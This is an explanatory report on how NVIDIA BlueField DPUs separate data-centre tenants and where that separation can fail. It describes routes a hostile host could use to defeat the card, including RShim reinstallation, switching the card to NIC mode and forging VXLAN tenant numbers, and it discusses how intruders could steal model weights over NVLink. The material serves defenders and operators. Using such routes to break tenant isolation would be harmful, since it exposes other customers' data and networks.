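# BlueField DPUs and SmartNICs as isolation boundary and attack surface

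## What is a DPU, and whom is it meant to protect from whom?

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system. It plugs into a server, called the host, and sits between the host and the data centre's network. Cloud companies and operators of AI data centres use DPUs to take over networking, storage and security work that would otherwise use up the host's processor, and to enforce the operator's rules from a place that the host's software is not supposed to reach. The second use matters because many customers, called tenants, share such a data centre. They do not trust one another, and the operator has no particular reason to trust any of them.

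NVIDIA sells its DPUs under the name BlueField. Amazon builds a comparable system, Nitro, for its own cloud. The other closely similar products are Intel's infrastructure processing unit (IPU) and AMD's Pensando cards.

### From network card to DPU

An ordinary network card has fixed circuits that wrap the host's messages in frames, send them, and unwrap the frames that arrive. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) traces two advances on this design. "Offload" cards added circuits for routine work such as computing checksums and tracking connections, but their owners could use only the functions the manufacturer had built in. SmartNICs made the card programmable, so an operator could write its own rules for handling packets.

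A DPU adds a general-purpose computer to the programmable card. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) describes the result as a small, separate network endpoint that is hardly part of the server.

Kfoury and colleagues acknowledge that "SmartNIC" has no agreed definition, and they use the word mainly for the newest generation, including DPUs. "DPU" can also stand for a deep-learning processor or for a memory chip that does some computing, neither of which is a network card. The broad usage is the least confusing. In it, a SmartNIC is any programmable network card, and a DPU is a SmartNIC that runs a full operating system.

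### Why clouds moved this work off the host

DPUs were originally meant to save money. Running a cloud takes a lot of processing that no customer rents, such as moving packets between virtual machines (VMs, the simulated computers that most cloud customers use), encrypting them, checking them against firewall rules, and fetching data from remote disks. Kfoury and colleagues put this overhead at up to 30% of a data centre's processing capacity. At 30%, an operator would need about 1.4 times as many servers as the customers' work alone requires. Both surveys take the figure from other sources, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

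According to *Azure Accelerated Networking* (Firestone, Putnam et al., 2018), a physical processor core in Microsoft's cloud rented for 10 to 11 cents an hour. Each core that Microsoft kept for its own networking therefore cost it up to $900 a year in lost rent, or $4,500 over the life of a server.

A standard called SR-IOV, which lets one card present itself as many, was already a partial remedy. The host's privileged software gets the full device, and each VM gets a virtual function (VF), a slice of the card that looks to the VM like its own network card. If two customers' VMs share a server, each loads an ordinary driver and sends and receives packets directly through its own VF, without waiting for the host's processor. A small switch inside the card sorts arriving packets by address.

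But the host's software also applied the firewall rules, so packets that bypassed it would bypass the rules too. Microsoft solved this by having that software examine the first packet of each new connection, work out what the rules required, and write the result into a table on the card. The card then handled every later packet of that connection by itself. Microsoft had put such cards in all new Azure servers since late 2015, and by 2018 the fleet had passed a million hosts.

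That design saved processor time, but the decisions still came from Microsoft's software on the host. This works as long as the provider controls the host. In a "bare-metal" rental, the provider gives up that control because the customer takes the whole machine and runs any operating system on it, with none of the provider's software underneath. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, gives the reasons customers want this: direct access to processor features, licence terms that rule out virtualization, and, in VMware's case, the wish to run its own virtualization software on Amazon's hardware. AI has added to the demand. According to NVIDIA, the industry is turning to bare metal to get the full benefit of GPUs.

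A customer renting a bare-metal server can delete any firewall that runs in its operating system. The provider therefore needs a control point that is physically in the server but outside the customer's control, and a card with its own processor is an obvious candidate. This is the security case for DPUs, and it would hold even if the card saved no processor time.

The savings vary. Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, moved the message-routing work of five scientific programs from the host to a BlueField-3. Three ran 13% to 55% faster. One barely changed and one slowed to 0.83 times its former speed, because the card's cores and memory are weaker than a server's.

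### Inside a BlueField-3

NVIDIA calls the BlueField-3 a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer", and its hardware fits that description. *Supported Interfaces*, a page of the card's user guide, describes a main chip that combines 8 or 16 Arm A78 processor cores, a ConnectX-7 network engine, and a switch for PCIe, the link that connects cards to a server's main board. The card also has 16 or 32 GB of memory, flash storage for starting up, and a 128 GB solid-state drive. The Arm cores and the Linux they run make up the Arm system, and the card ships with Ubuntu, a standard version of Linux. A separate 16-core processor, the data path accelerator, can run small programs on packets as they pass through.

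The ConnectX-7 engine moves packets at up to 400 gigabits per second, far too fast for the Arm cores to inspect each one. Microsoft's engineers had rejected cards built around general-purpose cores for this reason, and in 2018 they called the prospects of such designs at 400 gigabits bleak. BlueField solves this much as Microsoft did. An embedded switch in the engine forwards packets between the host, its VMs, the Arm system and the network. As NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains, the first packet of a new flow goes to the Arm system, where a software switch decides what to do with it. The software then writes a rule into the embedded switch, and the rest of the flow bypasses the Arm cores. NVIDIA calls the route through the Arm cores the slow path and the route that bypasses them the fast path. Unlike in Microsoft's older design, the deciding software runs on the card, where whoever controls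 the host cannot, in principle, reach it. When the card starts up, it blocks the host's network access until that software has loaded its rules.

An operator also needs a way to install and repair the card, and BlueField has two that matter for security.

RShim is a management interface that the host can reach over PCIe. According to NVIDIA's *SoC Management Interface (RShim)*, an outside machine can use it to install new software on the card, reset the Arm cores, open a console and read logs. Whoever owns RShim therefore has close to total control of the card. The owner can be either the host or a management controller, and an operator can lock or disable the host's access.

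The other is the card's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote administration. It has its own firmware and a dedicated one-gigabit network port. It can turn the card's power off and on and send the card a new software image to boot from. Servers commonly have their own BMC too, so a server with a BlueField card may contain four computers: the host, the Arm system and two management controllers.

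These features may be switched off on a BlueField card. NVIDIA sells the same chip as a "SuperNIC", a card for fast traffic between GPUs. BlueField-3 SuperNICs ship with the Arm cores inactive and in that state work as ordinary network adapters.

The three generations that matter differ mostly in scale:

| | BlueField-2 | BlueField-3 | BlueField-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor cores | 8 Arm A72 | 8 or 16 Arm A78 | 64 Arm Neoverse V2 |
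| Memory | 16 GB | 16 or 32 GB | up to 128 GB |
| Network speed | up to 200 Gb/s | up to 400 Gb/s | up to 800 Gb/s |
| Link to host | PCIe 4 | PCIe 5 | PCIe 6 |

The figures for the oldest card come from Kfoury and colleagues and from *In-Network Memory Access* (2025), and those for the newest come from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet. In BlueField-4, NVIDIA replaced the modest cores of earlier cards with a version of its Grace server processor, and it claims six times the computing power of BlueField-3. A storage version, also called BlueField-4, uses the newer Vera processor.

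BlueField cards before BlueField-4 were extras that a buyer could add to a finished server. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA said that it designs a BlueField into every system of its Vera Rubin AI platform, and presented the DPU as the platform's "trusted entity" (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

An AI server has two networks, one that connects it to users and storage and a much faster one that connects its GPUs to other GPUs. DPUs have so far controlled only the first. With a feature called Astra, BlueField-4 controls both. Dedicated links run from the DPU to the ConnectX-9 cards that serve the GPUs, and the operator's software on the DPU programs those cards without going through the host. The ConnectX-9 cards carry the GPU traffic and apply the rules, so the traffic does not pass through the DPU. This is how NVIDIA can advertise a DPU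 with an 800-gigabit port as controlling some 7 terabits per second. It also makes a BlueField-4 a more valuable target for an attacker than any earlier card, because it holds the settings for all of a server's network connections.

### Memory access, and what has to be trusted

Even if the card's software is separate from the host's, the card shares a PCIe link with the host and can use it for direct memory access (DMA), which means reading or writing the host's memory without involving the processor. When a packet arrives for a web server, for instance, the network card writes it into a buffer in the host's memory and only then alerts the processor. All fast network cards work this way. Remote DMA (RDMA) extends this across the network, so that one server can read a block of another's memory while the two cards do the copying. AI clusters depend on RDMA. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out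 that transfers that bypass the operating system also bypass all of its access checks.

On the host's side, a piece of hardware called the IOMMU checks and limits which memory a device can reach by DMA. Suppose the host sets aside one page of memory for incoming packets and enters that page in the IOMMU's tables. The card can then write to that page. If faulty or hostile firmware on the card tries to write to the next page, which holds an encryption key, the IOMMU blocks the attempt.

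An IOMMU's protection depends on its tables, which the host's operating system fills in. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting AI model weights on small devices, assumes an attacker who has taken over that operating system, can rewrite the tables, and can send DMA from a malicious device to any address left uncovered. The host's IOMMU also protects only the host's memory from devices, so a card that must be protected from its host needs other defences.

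The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the host enforces a rule that one customer's VM may not contact another customer's database, the trusted computing base includes the host's operating system and virtualization software, and a single serious flaw in either can defeat the rule. Moving enforcement to a BlueField that is properly locked against the host removes both from the trusted computing base. It also adds the card's firmware, its Linux operating system, the software switch, the BMC, and every person or program with the right to administer them.

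*SADRA* (2026), a proposal for access control in data centres that pool their memory, argues for moving enforcement onto a SmartNIC because it then applies to every remote request and a compromised host cannot tamper with it. These are two of the three properties in the classic definition of a reference monitor. The third is that the monitor be small enough to check completely, and a card that runs Ubuntu on 16 cores is far from meeting that requirement.

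### Four directions of attack

In a system with a DPU, attackers can come from places other than the host, so the simple picture of a dangerous host and a trustworthy card is incomplete. A defence against an attacker in one place may do nothing against an attacker in another.

**Host or virtual machine against card.** The attacker starts with administrator rights on the host, and may be an intruder or the legitimate customer renting the bare-metal server. A weaker attacker has only a VM with its virtual function and must find a flaw in how the card handles the VM's requests. Both want control of the card's Arm system or firmware, which could let them switch off the operator's rules, reach networks those rules block, or leave malicious code behind for the server's next customer. The risk depends heavily on configuration. NVIDIA ships BlueField-3 DPUs in a mode that treats the host's administrator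 as trusted, and an operator has to turn on zero-trust mode to prevent the host from administering the card.

**One tenant may attack another through a card they share.** The attacker has an ordinary paid-for VM and may never take control of anything else. The attacker would most like to get the other tenant's data, but may settle for inferring what that tenant is doing from small delays in the parts of the card both use, or for slowing that tenant down. In its user guide, NVIDIA promises VMs "guaranteed isolation and protection" through SR-IOV. Even if this vendor claim holds for the data itself, stopping one tenant from reading another's packets does not necessarily hide how long those packets took.

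**Management network against card.** This attacker has a foothold on the network that administrators use, or a stolen BMC password, and needs nothing from the host. The aim is again to control the card, and potentially many cards, since one management network usually serves a whole fleet. NVIDIA's *Deploying BlueField Software Using BFB from BMC* describes an internal USB connection between the BMC and the Arm system, enabled by default, over which the BMC can load a complete new set of software, from the start-up firmware to the operating system. NVIDIA's BMC manual also covers remote resets, changes of operating mode, and the settings for secure boot, in which each start-up stage checks the signature of the next. Zero-trust mode leaves this route open, because an operator who has locked out the host still needs a way in, and the BMC is one of the two that remain.

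**Card against host.** The attacker already controls the card's Arm system or firmware, most likely after a successful attack from the host or the management network. They can now read, alter or drop the server's unencrypted traffic, and may also be able to reach its memory, which on an AI server may hold model weights and users' prompts. NVIDIA's programming tools let software on the card copy data to and from buffers registered in the host's memory. *TurboRetry* (2026) describes the card's data path accelerator as able to access the memory of both the Arm system and the host with ordinary load and store instructions. How much of the host's memory a hostile card could actually reach depends on the IOMMU and how the host has configured it.

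Tenants have reason to care about protection from the DPU even if no outsider breaks into it, because the DPU belongs to the provider and enforces the provider's rules. It can protect the provider from tenants, and tenants from each other, but it does not protect a tenant from the provider or from anyone who gains the provider's access to the card.

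## How does a DPU keep tenants apart?

A DPU separates tenants by controlling where each packet may go, based on the card port it entered through and the rules the operator has loaded.

### One packet from a virtual machine

Suppose two customers' VMs share a server and each has its own VF. A program in the first VM sends a packet to a database on another server. The VM's driver puts the packet in a buffer and notifies the VF, and the card copies the packet out by DMA. The hardware identifies the sender by the queue on which the packet arrived. A hostile VM that writes a false source address into the packet still cannot make it arrive from another customer's VF.

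The embedded switch then looks for a rule that matches the packet's VF, addresses, protocol and port numbers. A new connection has no such rule yet, so the embedded switch passes the packet to a software switch on the Arm system, normally the open-source Open vSwitch (OVS). OVS handles each VF through a "representor", a port on the Arm side that stands for one function on the host side. According to NVIDIA's *Kernel Representors Model*, a representor carries packets between the software switch and the VF, and software also uses it to program the embedded switch with rules for that VF.

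OVS compares the packet with the operator's rules. One rule might allow this VF to reach the database server on the database's port, and attach the customer's private network number to everything the VF sends. If the rules forbid the packet, OVS drops it. Otherwise, OVS forwards the packet and writes a matching entry into the embedded switch, which handles later packets without the Arm cores.

Many operators also want connection tracking, which lets a rule depend on whether a packet belongs to a properly opened connection. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual Switch on DPU*, the card then offloads only established connections. A TCP connection must have completed its handshake, and a UDP flow must have had a reply. The software therefore handles the first few packets instead of only the first. By default, a tracked connection ages out of the hardware after 30 seconds, and if it resumes, its next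 packet goes back to the software.

A newly installed DPU does not isolate tenants from each other. On first boot, it sets up software switches that connect the host's ports to the network ports, which puts the host online. All the isolation comes from rules that the operator adds afterwards.

Connection tracking also does not support RoCE, the form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, and this gap matters for AI. NVIDIA's example configuration works around this with a rule that lets packets addressed to RoCE's UDP port skip tracking. The rule matches only the port number, so it also exempts anything else a tenant sends to that port. An operator can write a narrower rule, for instance one that names the servers allowed to exchange such packets, but the card still checks each packet on its own, with no record of who opened the connection.

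The hardware can hold only a limited number of connections. NVIDIA's *OVS-DOCA Hardware Acceleration*, which covers a version of OVS built on NVIDIA's own programming libraries, gives a default of 250,000 tracked connections and a maximum of two million. The number reached in practice may be much lower. In *BF3 Offload Limitations and Capacity Tuning for Improved Performance*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes loading a BlueField-3 with 400,000 rules and sending it 65,000 simultaneous sessions at five million packets a second. The card offloaded only about 45,000 of the sessions. The rest stayed on the slow path, which could not keep up and dropped packets. This is one user's account of a deliberately harsh test, but if it is accurate, the card failed in the safer direction by dropping packets it could not handle instead of letting them through unchecked. Other tenants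 on the same card could still suffer, so OVS-DOCA lets an operator cap how many packets per second each port may send to the slow path.

### A tenant who rents the whole server

When tenants rent VMs, the provider's virtualization software creates the VFs and gives each VM its own. A bare-metal server has no such software, so the DPU is the only part of the server that the provider still controls.

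The card doesn't need the host's help to keep tenants apart. Everything the server sends through the card arrives at the host's port, so the card can treat all of it as coming from one tenant, regardless of what the packet headers contain.

*RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN DPU Service v26_4 multi* (2026), NVIDIA's deployment guide for bare-metal servers, gives a detailed example. NVIDIA's engineers connected four servers, each with one BlueField-3, to a single fast switch and assigned two to a tenant called RED and two to a tenant called BLUE. Each card runs Host-Based Networking (HBN), a program that turns the card into a router. The DOCA Platform Framework (DPF), a management system, installs and configures HBN over a separate management network. DPF builds on Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers (packaged programs that share an operating system) across many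 machines.

HBN separates RED from BLUE with overlay networks, which are virtual networks whose packets travel inside the packets of the physical one. The card wraps each tenant packet in a new packet addressed to another card and adds a header with a number that identifies the tenant's network. This format, called VXLAN, adds about 50 bytes to each packet. Each tenant also has its own routing table, called a VRF, on the card.

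Suppose the first RED server, at address 10.0.121.1, sends a packet to the second, at 10.0.121.9. The two are on different subnets, so the packet first goes to a gateway address on the sender's own card. The card looks up the destination in RED's routing table and finds that it lies behind the other RED card. It wraps the packet, labels it with RED's number, 100001, and sends it. The physical switch needs to read only the outer addresses. The receiving card removes the wrapping, uses the number to pick RED's table, and delivers the packet.

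If the same server tries to reach a BLUE server at 10.0.122.1, the card finds no route in RED's table and replies that the destination is unreachable.

The cards fill in these tables by announcing to one another which addresses they can reach. They use BGP, the protocol that internet routers use for the same purpose, with an extension called EVPN. According to NVIDIA, EVPN gives each tenant isolated networks on top of the shared physical one. It marks every announced route with the tenant network it belongs to, so a route to a BLUE server ends up only in BLUE's tables. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* presents a second design, in which the card builds a private cloud for each tenant with OVN, another open-source networking system.

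A RED server cannot get into BLUE's network by creating a VXLAN packet with BLUE's number. The card treats that packet as ordinary data and wraps it in another VXLAN packet with RED's number. NVIDIA's *HBN Service Release Notes* list this nesting as a supported feature, since some tenants want to run their own overlays.

Tenant separation depends on every card writing the correct number in the VXLAN header. A receiving card identifies the tenant only by that number, and VXLAN neither signs nor encrypts the header. The physical switch's configuration in the guide does not mention RED or BLUE.

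NVIDIA's engineers checked the isolation with pings. The first RED server got answers from the second in under a millisecond, and all six of its pings to the BLUE servers failed. This confirms that the configuration works as intended, but it is little evidence that it would stop a tenant who is actively trying to break out. In a speed test, RED's servers exchanged ordinary TCP traffic at 185 gigabits per second over 200-gigabit links, so the wrapping and routing slow traffic only slightly.

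A few lines in a configuration file assign each server to a tenant by matching its card's serial number to RED or BLUE. Since version 3.4.0, HBN has checked its configuration at start-up and refused to run if it finds an error, whereas earlier versions fell back on the last configuration that worked. But a file that assigns a server to the wrong tenant can still be valid, in which case HBN will apply it.

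### Rules inside one tenant's network

Separating BLUE from RED does not stop an intruder who has broken into one RED server from moving to another. The usual defence is microsegmentation, which sets rules for traffic between individual workloads. The rules might let a web server contact an application server, and the application server contact a database, but block the web server from contacting the database directly. Operators commonly enforce such rules in the host's operating system, where an intruder with administrator rights can remove them.

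*HardWhale*, a 2024 paper by Myoungsung You, Jaehyun Nam and colleagues at the Korean universities KAIST and Dankook, shows the problem and a possible remedy. The researchers started with Cilium, a popular tool for protecting containers. Cilium gives each container a label such as "frontend" or "backend" and attaches the label to packets bound for other servers. At first, it stopped a container on server A from reaching a database on server B. The researchers then assumed that an attacker had escaped from the container and taken over server A's operating system. The attacker could then replace Cilium's rules on server A and put a false label on outgoing packets. Cilium on server B was still working, but it accepted the false label and let the packets in.

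The remedy was to move the rules onto a BlueField-2 card in each server and lock the host out of the card. The same attack then failed because the card worked out the labels itself and discarded any packet with a source address that did not belong to server A. On connections that the rules allowed, the card also looked inside the packets and dropped those that contained a known exploit. A central manager sent new rules to the cards over an encrypted channel that the host's software could not read. Web traffic ran about three times as fast as with the software tools.

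The protection covers traffic between servers better than traffic within one. Packets between two containers on the same server normally don't reach a network card. HardWhale routes them through the card by giving each container its own VF, but the program that sets this up runs on the host, so whoever controls the host can undo it. The HardWhale paper acknowledges this and argues that such an attacker already has access to everything on that server. The design also seems to let the attacker pose as any container on that server, because the card recognises containers by their addresses and the attacker now controls all of the server's addresses.

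NVIDIA's own software can do some of this. OVS-DOCA can write a group number into the VXLAN header and match on it at the other end, much as HardWhale does with labels. HBN has packet filters, but the release notes give a tested maximum of only 100 filter rules and eight tenant routing tables on each BlueField-3, and stateless filters do not work for IPv6. A hundred rules are probably plenty for a rented server that needs only storage and a handful of services, but they would be too few for a server with several hundred containers, each with its own list of permitted contacts.

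### The DPU as a reference monitor

A reference monitor must check every access, be impossible for attackers to tamper with, and be small enough to verify completely.

*SADRA* bases its argument for the first two on the card's position and interface. All of a server's requests for memory in other machines must leave through the card. The host can submit these requests, but it cannot change the card's rules or bypass them.

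SADRA checks each request twice. The card in the requesting server checks that the process making the request has permission, and the card at the memory checks that the permission is still in force. The card at the memory would not be enough alone, because it would have to rely on the host to identify the process, and a compromised host could identify the wrong one. The requesting server's card also needs the second check, because it may not yet have received notice that the permission was withdrawn. In a prototype, the double check reduced throughput only slightly, to 89.5 gigabits per second, compared with 90 to 91 without it.

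Withdrawn permissions are a problem for BlueField too. The embedded switch checks every packet, but it checks against stored rules that reflect the software's earlier decisions. If an operator withdraws a permission, the software must find and remove the old hardware rule before the change takes effect. Read strictly, "invoked on every access" requires a check against current permissions, which a fast path can only approximate.

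### Traffic that avoids the DPU

The larger difficulty with the first condition is that much of the traffic in an AI cluster goes nowhere near an enforcing DPU.

| Traffic | Server with BlueField-3 | Vera Rubin server with Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To users, storage and the internet | Passes through the DPU | Passes through the DPU |
| Between GPUs in different servers, over Ethernet | Passes through SuperNICs, which may have their Arm cores inactive | Passes through ConnectX-9 cards that apply the DPU's rules |
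| Between GPUs over NVLink | Avoids the DPU | Avoids the DPU |
| Between containers on one server | Avoids the DPU unless each container has its own VF | Avoids the DPU unless each container has its own VF |

NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection for making several GPUs work as one. NVIDIA lists it as a separate network from those BlueField serves. When one GPU reads another's memory over NVLink, no packet reaches a network card.

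GPUs that are further apart communicate through SuperNICs. When a BlueField-3 SuperNIC's Arm cores are inactive, the host's software configures it, and it has no software switch or operator rules. If several tenants share that network, the physical switches have to keep them apart.

Even on the ordinary network, a host may be able to bypass the DPU. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a companion to the RED and BLUE guide, treats the host as untrusted and specifies a port on the DPU as the host's only network interface. Yet the guide's sample host settings include a second port that is not on the DPU, presumably for the convenience of the people running the lab. That port has an address on the same subnet as the DPU's BMC. An operator who copied these settings into production would give an untrusted host a way around the DPU and a chance to attack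 the BMC that controls it.

These gaps matter for preventing the theft of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte. An intruder who controls a server with a copy could send it out through an unrestricted 400-gigabit port in 20 seconds. A DPU can block every destination except the few that the server needs, and it can limit speed. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, which gives the operator time to notice. If the intruder hides the weights in encrypted traffic to a permitted destination, the DPU can do little except slow the transfer.

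But the intruder does not have to send the weights out through that server. If they also have a foothold on another server, they can copy the weights there over NVLink or the GPU network at full speed, and no DPU will detect the transfer. The copy alone does not get the weights out of the building, because those networks normally connect GPUs only to other GPUs. But it lets the intruder choose an easier exit, such as a server that answers requests from the internet or one with an unfiltered management port. Every server that can be reached over the GPU network from the servers holding the weights therefore needs rules as strict as theirs.

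Astra, a BlueField-4 feature, is meant to close part of this gap by letting the DPU program the server's ConnectX-9 cards. In earlier designs, according to NVIDIA, software on the host configured the cards on the GPU network. With Astra, the operator sends rules through the DPU's own management port. HBN handles the network for users and storage, while OVS-DOCA sets the rules for the GPU network. A tenant can send data through a ConnectX-9 card but cannot access its management functions.

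If Astra works as NVIDIA describes, an intruder could no longer move weights freely between servers over Ethernet. The operator could, for example, block all GPU traffic between machines that hold weights and machines that face the internet. NVIDIA says the DPU now controls all network traffic in and out of the server, but this does not include NVLink, which connects 72 GPUs across many servers in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. NVIDIA offers Astra only in "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards.

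### Who could tamper with the card

Whether BlueField meets the second condition depends on where the attacker is. There is good reason to think it does when the attacker is on the host, provided that the operator has switched on zero-trust mode. *A survey on security applications with SmartNICs* (Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues, 2025) lists the separation between the operator's code and the tenants' programs among the reasons for growing interest in such cards. The HardWhale experiments provide small-scale evidence of protection against the host, since an attacker who controlled the host's operating system could not use that control to change the card's rules.

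SADRA's claim of tamper resistance assumes that its entire trusted computing base works correctly, including any firmware or management component that can change the card's permissions. Attacks on those components are out of scope, as are side channels and physical attacks.

By that definition, the trusted computing base in the RED and BLUE example is large. DPF's control software runs in three VMs on a single machine, which also hosts the firewall and the server administrators log in through. Anyone who took over that machine could reassign servers between RED and BLUE. NVIDIA also instructs operators to set the same BMC root password on every DPU that DPF manages, so one stolen password gives access to all of those BMCs. A production operator would probably spread these functions over several machines. But some central system must still be able to rewrite the rules on every card, because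 that is how the operator changes them.

### Whether anyone could verify it

BlueField does worst on the third condition. SADRA's designers could attempt verification because they built their checks as fixed logic on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and kept host software off the enforcement path. They proved four security properties for a formal model of the system and checked the model with SPIN, a program that searches a model's possible states for violations. This work verifies those properties for the design but not for the finished circuits.

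A similar proof for everything on a BlueField card is not yet feasible. In the setup from NVIDIA's companion guide, which adds threat detection to HBN, one card runs 10 Kubernetes pods (small groups of containers) and the other runs 13, in addition to Linux, OVS and the firmware. Only a few of these programs decide what happens to tenants' packets. The others assign addresses, connect containers to one another or look up names, but a flaw in any that run with high privileges could let an attacker control the programs that handle tenants' packets.

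NVIDIA lists many known issues in the DPU's software. OVS may hang or crash with 16,000 overlay routes and 4,000 physical ones. If a server reboots suddenly, leftover filter rules can prevent HBN's network from coming back up. Faults like these cut tenants off from the network but do not expose one tenant to another.

A fault that lets traffic through without protection is more serious, and NVIDIA has documented one in IPsec, a standard way of encrypting packets between two machines. The machines first agree on keys and settings, which together form a "security association". Because a key becomes less safe the more data it encrypts, an operator can limit the number of packets sent under one association. When the limit is reached, the association ends and the machines need a new one. BlueField can encrypt a VM's packets in hardware, invisibly to the VM.

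NVIDIA warns in its *Known Issues* for BlueField software version 3.9.2 that this limit works only for traffic from the card's own Arm system. If an operator sets it for a VM's traffic, the card deletes the security association once the VM reaches the limit, but "traffic could still pass as plain text" when the card should stop sending it. NVIDIA listed no workaround.

The problem affected one combination of settings in an old release; by 2026 the software had reached version 4.15. Even without an attacker, an operator who followed good practice by limiting the use of each key could have accidentally sent a tenant's data unencrypted. The tenant's VM would have had no sign that encryption had stopped, because it had never handled the encryption itself.

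## What does zero-trust mode take away from the host?

Zero-trust mode removes the host administrator's power to manage the card, which BlueField DPUs allow by default. A tenant who rents a whole server has root (full administrator rights) on it, so the barrier between RED and BLUE would not hold against a hostile RED tenant if the operator had left the card in its default mode.

### The three modes

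NVIDIA documents three modes for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards:

| | NIC mode | DPU mode | Zero-trust mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the Arm cores run? | BlueField-3: no. BlueField-2: yes, but they do not handle traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Who controls the traffic? | The host | The Arm system | The Arm system |
| Is the host trusted? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the host change the mode? | Yes, to DPU mode, unless the operator locks this | Yes, to NIC mode, unless the operator locks this | No |
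| Which products ship in it? | SuperNICs | DPUs | None |

NIC mode turns the card into an ordinary network adapter, which saves power and improves network performance, but the card still contains its own Arm computer. On a BlueField-2 in NIC mode, users can still log in to that computer. On a BlueField-3, Linux normally stays off, but NVIDIA notes that it boots during a software update, and the host can start such an update. The H20 converged accelerator, a board that combines a GPU with a BlueField, can run only in NIC mode, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField Modes of Operation* (May 2025).

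DPU mode does not provide isolation, even though the Arm system controls the embedded switch. NVIDIA still classes the host as trusted in this mode, and describes the card as managed by "the data center and host administrator", whose tasks include updating the card's firmware and changing its mode. This is convenient when the same staff run both the network and the servers, but in a bare-metal rental it gives those tasks to the customer, who is the host administrator.

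*SADRA* lists BlueField among deployed systems that put security functions outside the control of host software. This fairly describes zero-trust mode, but not the DPUs' default mode.

### What root on the host can do in DPU mode

The most powerful tool is RShim, which appears on the host as a separate PCIe device alongside the card's network ports. Once the administrator loads NVIDIA's RShim driver, the host gets a private network link to the card, in addition to RShim's console, reset and reinstallation functions.

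A good password offers some protection on the console and the network link, since both lead to a login prompt. It doesn't protect against reinstallation, because the card then boots from an image the host supplies instead of from its own flash storage, and the old system's password check never runs. According to NVIDIA, the image also includes firmware for the network engine.

If the RED tenant does this to the card in a rented server, the operator's routing software disappears, along with the rules that kept RED away from BLUE. Secure boot may reject an altered image, but it should accept a genuine NVIDIA image, which doesn't include the operator's rules. The tenant can also supply configuration settings during installation. The tenant would then probably be the administrator of a working card.

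NVIDIA's *Glossary* for its Infra Controller (NICo), a system for running bare-metal servers, describes a single socket on the card that serves both the Arm system's management traffic and the card's BMC. A tenant who controls the Arm system could therefore also send packets into the management network, which a rented server should never be able to reach.

Someone with root on the host can also defeat the card without installing anything. By default, the host can switch the card from DPU mode to NIC mode from its command line or start-up menu. Once a BlueField-3 resets into NIC mode, its Arm cores are inactive and none of the operator's software runs. With no card software to wrap its packets, a RED server could write BLUE's number into a VXLAN header itself, and a BLUE card might accept the packet.

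By default, the host can also switch a card from NIC mode to DPU mode. This matters for AI servers with several BlueField-3 SuperNICs, which ship in NIC mode. A tenant could in principle activate a SuperNIC's Arm cores this way and use RShim to install hidden software that would survive wiping the server's drives. Locking down the server's one DPU but not its SuperNICs doesn't prevent this. NVIDIA lets operators block the host from switching modes in either direction.

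### The restrictions one by one

NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* describes a command-line tool for locking out the host. The operator runs it on the Arm system to set the host's level to "restricted" or back to "privileged". Four optional flags disable RShim, port ownership, hardware counters and the tracer. Firmware flashing has no flag of its own because the restricted level already limits it. NVIDIA doesn't describe the attacks these operations allow, but most follow from what each operation does.

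Disabling **RShim** matters more than the other four restrictions combined, because it closes the console, private link, reset and reinstallation routes described above.

**Port ownership.** A port's owner can change settings that affect everyone who uses the port. According to DOKK's *mstprivhost*, a manual page for a near-identical tool, a restricted host can neither change these settings nor reach those of other hosts attached to the same card. Without this restriction, a tenant could disrupt the physical link the Arm system also depends on.

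**Hardware counters** record the total traffic through the physical port, which can include traffic from the Arm system or from another host on a shared card. A tenant who reads the counters often enough could learn when others are busy, even without seeing their packets.

**The tracer** is a diagnostic tool that records what the card's firmware is doing. This record would be very useful to an attacker looking for a firmware flaw, because it shows how the firmware reacts to each malformed request.

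**Firmware flashing.** A host that can write to the card's flash storage could try to install malicious firmware that would remain after the tenancy ends. If the card accepts only firmware with a valid signature, the host may still be able to install an older signed version with a known flaw, unless the card also refuses downgrades.

These restrictions are separate settings, so "zero-trust mode" can describe cards locked to different degrees. An operator who sets the restricted level with mlxprivhost but omits the RShim flag would apparently leave the most dangerous route open.

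The card's BMC offers a safer shortcut. An operator can choose a preset called "Restricted", which turns off 12 separate permissions at once, including RShim (NVIDIA, *NIC Subsystem Management*, 2026). NVIDIA added it to the BMC manual in February 2026, for BlueField-3 only. Several of the 12 go beyond the original five, so the host also can no longer reset the network engine, replace the algorithm that slows traffic when the network is congested, or change the stored settings for the card's internal processor.

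An individual permission overrides the preset's overall level when the two conflict. The BMC guards against this by refusing to move to the restricted level while any of six permissions is explicitly enabled. But the six do not include permission to replace the congestion algorithm or to change the host's own stored settings, so a card could apparently report "Restricted" and still allow both. An operator should therefore check every permission, not only the overall level.

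### The gap before the power cycle

Some restrictions do not take effect when the operator sets them. A restart reloads a computer's software and may leave the power on throughout, whereas a power cycle cuts the power and restores it. The timing depends on which tool the operator uses:

| Restriction | Set with mlxprivhost | Set through the card's BMC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted level, including firmware flashing | At once | After a power cycle |
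| Port ownership, counters, tracer | After a firmware reset | After a power cycle |
| RShim | After a power cycle | After a power cycle |

An older NVIDIA guide requires a shutdown and power cycle after any of the four flags is used. Since NVIDIA's documents differ, the safe course is to power-cycle the server after every change.

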